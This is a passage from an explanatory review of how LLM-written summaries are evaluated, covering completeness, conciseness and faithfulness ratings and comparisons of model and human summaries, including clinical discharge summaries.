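The trade-off isn't fixed, though. With a balanced target, the same model reached 0.70 and 0.69, and a version trained for summarization reached 0.68 and 0.97. The balanced averages include some summaries that the researchers left out of the other averages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, replacing an unimportant sentence with an important one can often improve a poor summary in both respects. The two goals seriously conflict only when most of what remains is worth including.

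Comparisons between models are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues scored 28 models, including GPT-5 and others from 2025, using the key-fact formulas and an LLM judge. Weak models tended to score low on both completeness and conciseness. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, scored 43% for completeness and 70% for conciseness. Among the stronger models, GPT-5 was the most complete at 82% and scored 81% for conciseness. GLM-4.6-Thinking was the most concise of them at 86% but scored only 62% for completeness.

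Which of those two models wrote better summaries depends on what the summaries were for. The prompt only asked for a summary of the conversation, so the length was left to each model. Length matters more for long sources, and the meetings had about 20 key facts each, compared with about nine in the everyday conversations. For meetings, GPT-5 scored 81% for completeness and 64% for conciseness, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% and 74%. A colleague who missed the meeting might want GPT-5's summary, while a manager with only half a minute to read might prefer DeepSeek-R1's.

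Raters face the same uncertainty, and which model they mark down can depend on the reader they imagine. Lozano and colleagues settled much of this before anyone wrote a summary by asking the specialists for 200 to 300 words that would help clinicians and trainees in practice. This set a standard for both excessive length and missing information.

A fixed length also makes the two ratings easier to interpret together. If every summary must be 200 words, a sentence of padding takes the place of something useful, so coverage scores partly reflect conciseness. Laban and colleagues fixed the number of bullet points because length can distort comparisons. If researchers can't set a length, they should at least report the average length with the scores. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model with high coverage chose its content well or just wrote more.

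### Invented claims in complete, concise summaries

A coverage rater searches the summary for the source's important points, a task that doesn't direct the rater to invented claims. If the first sentence of the summary above read "Faulty wiring started a fire at the factory on Tuesday, and it burned for six hours", it would still convey two key facts, and neither score would change.

An invented claim in a sentence of its own can lower the conciseness score, because the sentence conveys no key fact. A true sentence about a minor detail, such as the opening hours, would lower the score by the same amount, so the lower score would give a developer no reason to suspect an invented claim.

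Song and colleagues illustrate their method with a three-sentence summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria. Only one sentence is free of factual errors, but two count as concise because they convey key facts. At least one sentence therefore contains an error but still raises the conciseness score. The summary scores 75% for completeness, 66% for conciseness and 33% for faithfulness.

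A whole system's scores for coverage, faithfulness and conciseness can also diverge. In the human labels that Lee and colleagues collected, Claude 2.1 was the most faithful of the nine models, at 97%, but conveyed only 50% of the key facts. GPT-4 Turbo was almost as faithful and conveyed 66%. In the automatic scores from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5's summaries of everyday conversations were about as complete as its summaries of meetings and more concise (88% against 64%), but about 7% of their facts were unsupported, compared with about 2% for meetings.

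## What the ratings show when model and human summaries are compared

An average faithfulness rating of 4.5 is easier to interpret if we know how human-written summaries of the same sources would score. Several research teams have had raters judge model and human summaries without telling them which were which. The results conflict, partly because the teams asked the raters different questions.

### People ahead on content, models level on conciseness

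In the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, which covered 1,820 sources, human summaries averaged 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the five models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. Conciseness scores were similar, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's differed significantly from the human scores.

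Raters didn't find the human summaries clearly more concise, even though these were shorter relative to their sources in all five collections and conveyed more of the important content. This may be because the rubric covers repetition and padding, which a long summary can avoid. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' simpler sentences also make their summaries seem concise. Either way, conciseness ratings don't show which summary is quicker to read.

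The models' training data might have included the published human summaries, so Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write new ones for 24 sources in each collection. The workers got the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours per source and could not use AI tools. The table shows the average human score minus the average score of the five models, as a range over the five collections.

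| Dimension | Published human summaries | New human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.34 to +0.45 | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| Faithfulness | +0.29 to +0.38 | +0.32 to +0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.12 to −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 to +0.07 | −0.07 to +0.08 |

The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every collection, by 0.03 to 0.09 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that exposure to the published summaries had made the gap look smaller than it was. Alternatively, the new writers may have done better because they had the models' detailed instructions, which the original writers never saw. The result is still evidence against the idea that only professional writers can beat these models.

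### How small gaps produce high win rates

Raters also ranked the summaries overall, with no ties allowed. They placed the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, which sounds like a much bigger lead than a third of a point.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a rater scores the human summary one point higher than the model's for faithfulness on 30 of 100 sources, and scores the two equally on the other 70. The average gap is 0.3 points. If the rater broke the ties by tossing a coin, the human summary would win about 65 times. To win 90 times, it would have to win 60 of the 70 ties. That could easily happen, because two summaries that both get a 4 may differ in quality, and the rater can break a tie on faithfulness by considering informativeness, where the human summaries also led.

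A win rate measures how often one summary beats another, but not by how much. If a person's summaries were always slightly better, they would win every time, even though a reader might never notice the difference.

Liu and colleagues also tried other prompts and settings on 120 sources. The human win rate against the average of the five models stayed between 0.66 and 0.75 for informativeness and between 0.64 and 0.74 for faithfulness. It was highest when the models got only a one-sentence instruction, and fell a little when they had to list the main claims before writing or correct their own drafts. With so few sources, I suspect most of these differences are noise.

 

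### Checking claims against outside knowledge

Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods that split each summary into claims and check each claim with GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models under test. When GPT-5.4 could use both the source and the web, the human summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the automatic evaluator could use only the source, the human summaries kept a lead of about 0.06 over the model summaries in four collections but fell behind in the popular-science one, where they scored 0.689 and the models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. But human raters, who could look up some claims elsewhere, had rated the human summaries in that collection about 0.37 points higher than the models' for faithfulness.

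The researchers also had the five models write an abstract of the study itself, so the people checking the abstracts knew the source thoroughly. They found eight errors in total, with at least one in every abstract. Claude's abstract gave the agreement statistic as Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha, and the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven. This is only one document, but a rater who didn't know the paper could easily have missed both errors.

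### Why earlier studies favoured the models

Three years earlier, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each of five tasks, including news, dialogue and computer code, two graduate students compared summaries of 50 sources in pairs and chose the better one overall. The students preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human ones in every task.

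Liu and colleagues argue that raters making an overall choice judge fluency together with content, so a fluent summary can win even if it leaves things out. That is plausible, and Dai and colleagues cite evidence that raters who simply rank summaries follow their own preferences, such as for a certain length. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the raters in the 2026 study also ranked the summaries overall and favoured the human ones. They had just scored four separate dimensions, which may have drawn their attention to content, as an error checklist did for the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

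Raters in the study by Pu and colleagues found 151 sentences with hallucinations in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. Of the 151, 108 came from two tasks, summarizing code and summarizing news stories with several source articles. Most of those were unsupported additions, which might have been true. Based on the reported percentages, about 44 of the human hallucinations and 26 of GPT-4's contradicted the source. Counting unsupported additions as hallucinations therefore accounts for much of the difference, but these human summaries also contained more contradictions than GPT-4's.

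Human summaries can lose to model summaries simply because they were written for another purpose. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), model summaries received 83% of the votes for best summary on a sample of 30. The human summaries came from reviews of research papers, and the researchers warn against concluding that the model summaries were better, because differences in what the writers were trying to communicate can sway raters.

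*References Matter* (2025) reports a fairer comparison, using human summaries written under guidelines to stand in for the full document. For each of 48 documents, three master's students rated five human summaries and four summaries by 2024 models. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.61 for consistency (faithfulness), the human summaries and Claude 3.5's both averaged 4.48, and a small Llama 3 model's averaged 4.14.

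The students also picked the best and worst of the nine summaries. GPT-4o, the most faithful, got 11% of the votes for best, about what it would get by chance. Llama 3, the least faithful, got 12%. It had scored much higher than GPT-4o for coherence, which probably made up for its errors for some raters. But Llama 3 also got the most votes for worst, at 20%.

When two summaries are about equally good, a rater's overall choice may reflect little more than taste. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports that after crowd workers disagreed, the researchers compared pairs of summaries themselves. Their average agreement with each other was 0.044, barely above chance.

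### Equal totals in a Dutch hospital

Doctors have run similar comparisons on discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) paired 292 physician-written summaries from one week in April 2025 with versions by GPT-4o. The cases came from 16 departments of a Dutch academic hospital. Two clinicians from a pool of eight, half of them junior, scored each pair from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. They had written instructions but no practice session.

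| Measure | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14 | 14 |
| Both clinicians would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Average length in words | 124 | 204 |

The differences in completeness and conciseness were both significant (p < 0.001), but they were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total. Adding the scores treats a missing fact as no worse than padding. Suppose three summaries each score 3 on one measure and 5 on the other two. The first leaves out the follow-up plan, the second gives the wrong dose of a drug, and the third is accurate but rambles. All three total 13, although the first two could harm the patient and the third would only waste the next doctor's time.

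The two clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. At least one answered no for 43 of GPT-4o's summaries and 13 of the physicians'. Mehri and colleagues point out that the clinicians may have distrusted the model's summaries because they recognised its style. Missing information probably lowered their trust too, since 20 of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of those left out the course of the patient's illness in hospital.

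The medians don't show these cases. GPT-4o's median for correctness was 5.0 in every department, yet some of its neurology summaries scored as low as 2.0. With 292 summaries, the median could be 5 even if nearly half contained an error.

Agreement between raters was high. Gwet's AC2, the statistic less distorted by lopsided scores, was 0.87 for the total scores of GPT-4o's summaries and 0.85 for those of the physicians' summaries. The lowest value was 0.74, for the completeness of GPT-4o's summaries.

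The clinicians reported no hallucinations, but they didn't have the patients' full records, so they could spot an invented detail only if it was implausible or contradicted the other summary. Mehri and colleagues reply that a family doctor reads a discharge summary under the same conditions. That supports using the ratings to judge whether a summary is usable, but the correctness scores are still weak evidence of faithfulness.

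### After doctors edit the draft

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to correct a model's draft. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested this kind of correction on 100 admissions from December 2023. A tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drafted a summary of each hospital stay. Junior doctors read the patient's record for 10 minutes, then improved the model's draft and the physician's original summary, with three minutes for each.

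Eight senior doctors compared the edited versions. Two doctors judged each pair, for 200 evaluations in all. For each quality, they rated the two texts as even or gave one a slight or significant advantage. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −10 (physician's text significantly better) to +10 (model's text significantly better).

Compared with the physicians' texts, the edited model texts averaged +3.00 for completeness and −0.98 for freedom from invented or wrong content. Conciseness and the combined score did not differ significantly, so anyone reading only the combined score would have missed the differences in completeness and errors. The physician's text was freer of errors in 52 evaluations, the model's was in 19, and the two were even in 129. In most of the 52, the physician's advantage was slight.

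Two doctors judging the same pair gave exactly the same answer only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. The 47% was for invented content, where agreement was no better than chance. Nearly two-thirds of those answers were "even", so two doctors answering at random in the same proportions would match about as often. The overall lean towards the physicians' texts may still be real, but these answers can't reliably identify which texts contained errors. Small and colleagues also treated the 200 evaluations as independent, although they came from only 100 pairs of texts.

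The model's summaries were less complete than the physicians' in the Dutch hospital but more complete in New York. Length is a likely reason. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the Dutch physicians', while the New York tool's drafts averaged 282 words, compared with 226 for the physicians'. The New York team had also spent six weeks refining its prompt to match the quality standard that the raters later used.

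### Similar ratings, different numbers of errors

To learn whether similarly rated summaries can contain different numbers of errors, researchers have to collect ratings and error counts for the same summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) reports both for summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the narrative part of a discharge summary for each stay.

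Two hospital physicians checked each narrative against the patient's notes. They listed every inaccuracy, omission and hallucination, and scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. A third person merged the duplicates. The two physicians also rated the narrative's quality from 1 to 5. Two doctors from outside the hospital service, who hadn't searched for errors, rated its quality on the same scale.

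| Measure (average) | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
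| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The overall ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), and neither did the reviewers' preferences, but GPT-4 Turbo's narratives contained 60% more errors. The overall ratings alone would not have revealed this difference.

The ratings of separate dimensions reflected the errors better than the overall score did. Omissions account for 0.89 of the model's 1.09 extra errors per narrative, and its comprehensiveness rating was 0.41 points lower. Nobody rated accuracy separately, so the extra inaccuracies could affect only the overall score, where the model's better concision and coherence may have offset them.

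Errors by the model and by physicians were about equally harmful on average, but the model's narratives contained more errors, which probably explains their higher overall harm score. Both overall scores were below 1, the level for emotional distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by physicians, had the potential to cause permanent harm. Ten of these were omissions, which a check for invented content alone would have missed.

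Ratings and error counts can also agree. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes were rated 0.38 points higher on correctness than notes written by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The rate of incorrectness was 2.0% for the physicians' notes and 9.6% for the model's, so a 0.38-point gap in ratings accompanied a nearly fivefold difference in error rates.

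Error counts also depend on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2024) found hallucinations in 42 of 100 GPT-4 summaries. In 15 cases the model had filled in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy. In others it had added follow-up advice that was often appropriate but wasn't in the notes. When the researchers stopped counting these kinds of error, the number of summaries with no errors rose from 33 to 47.
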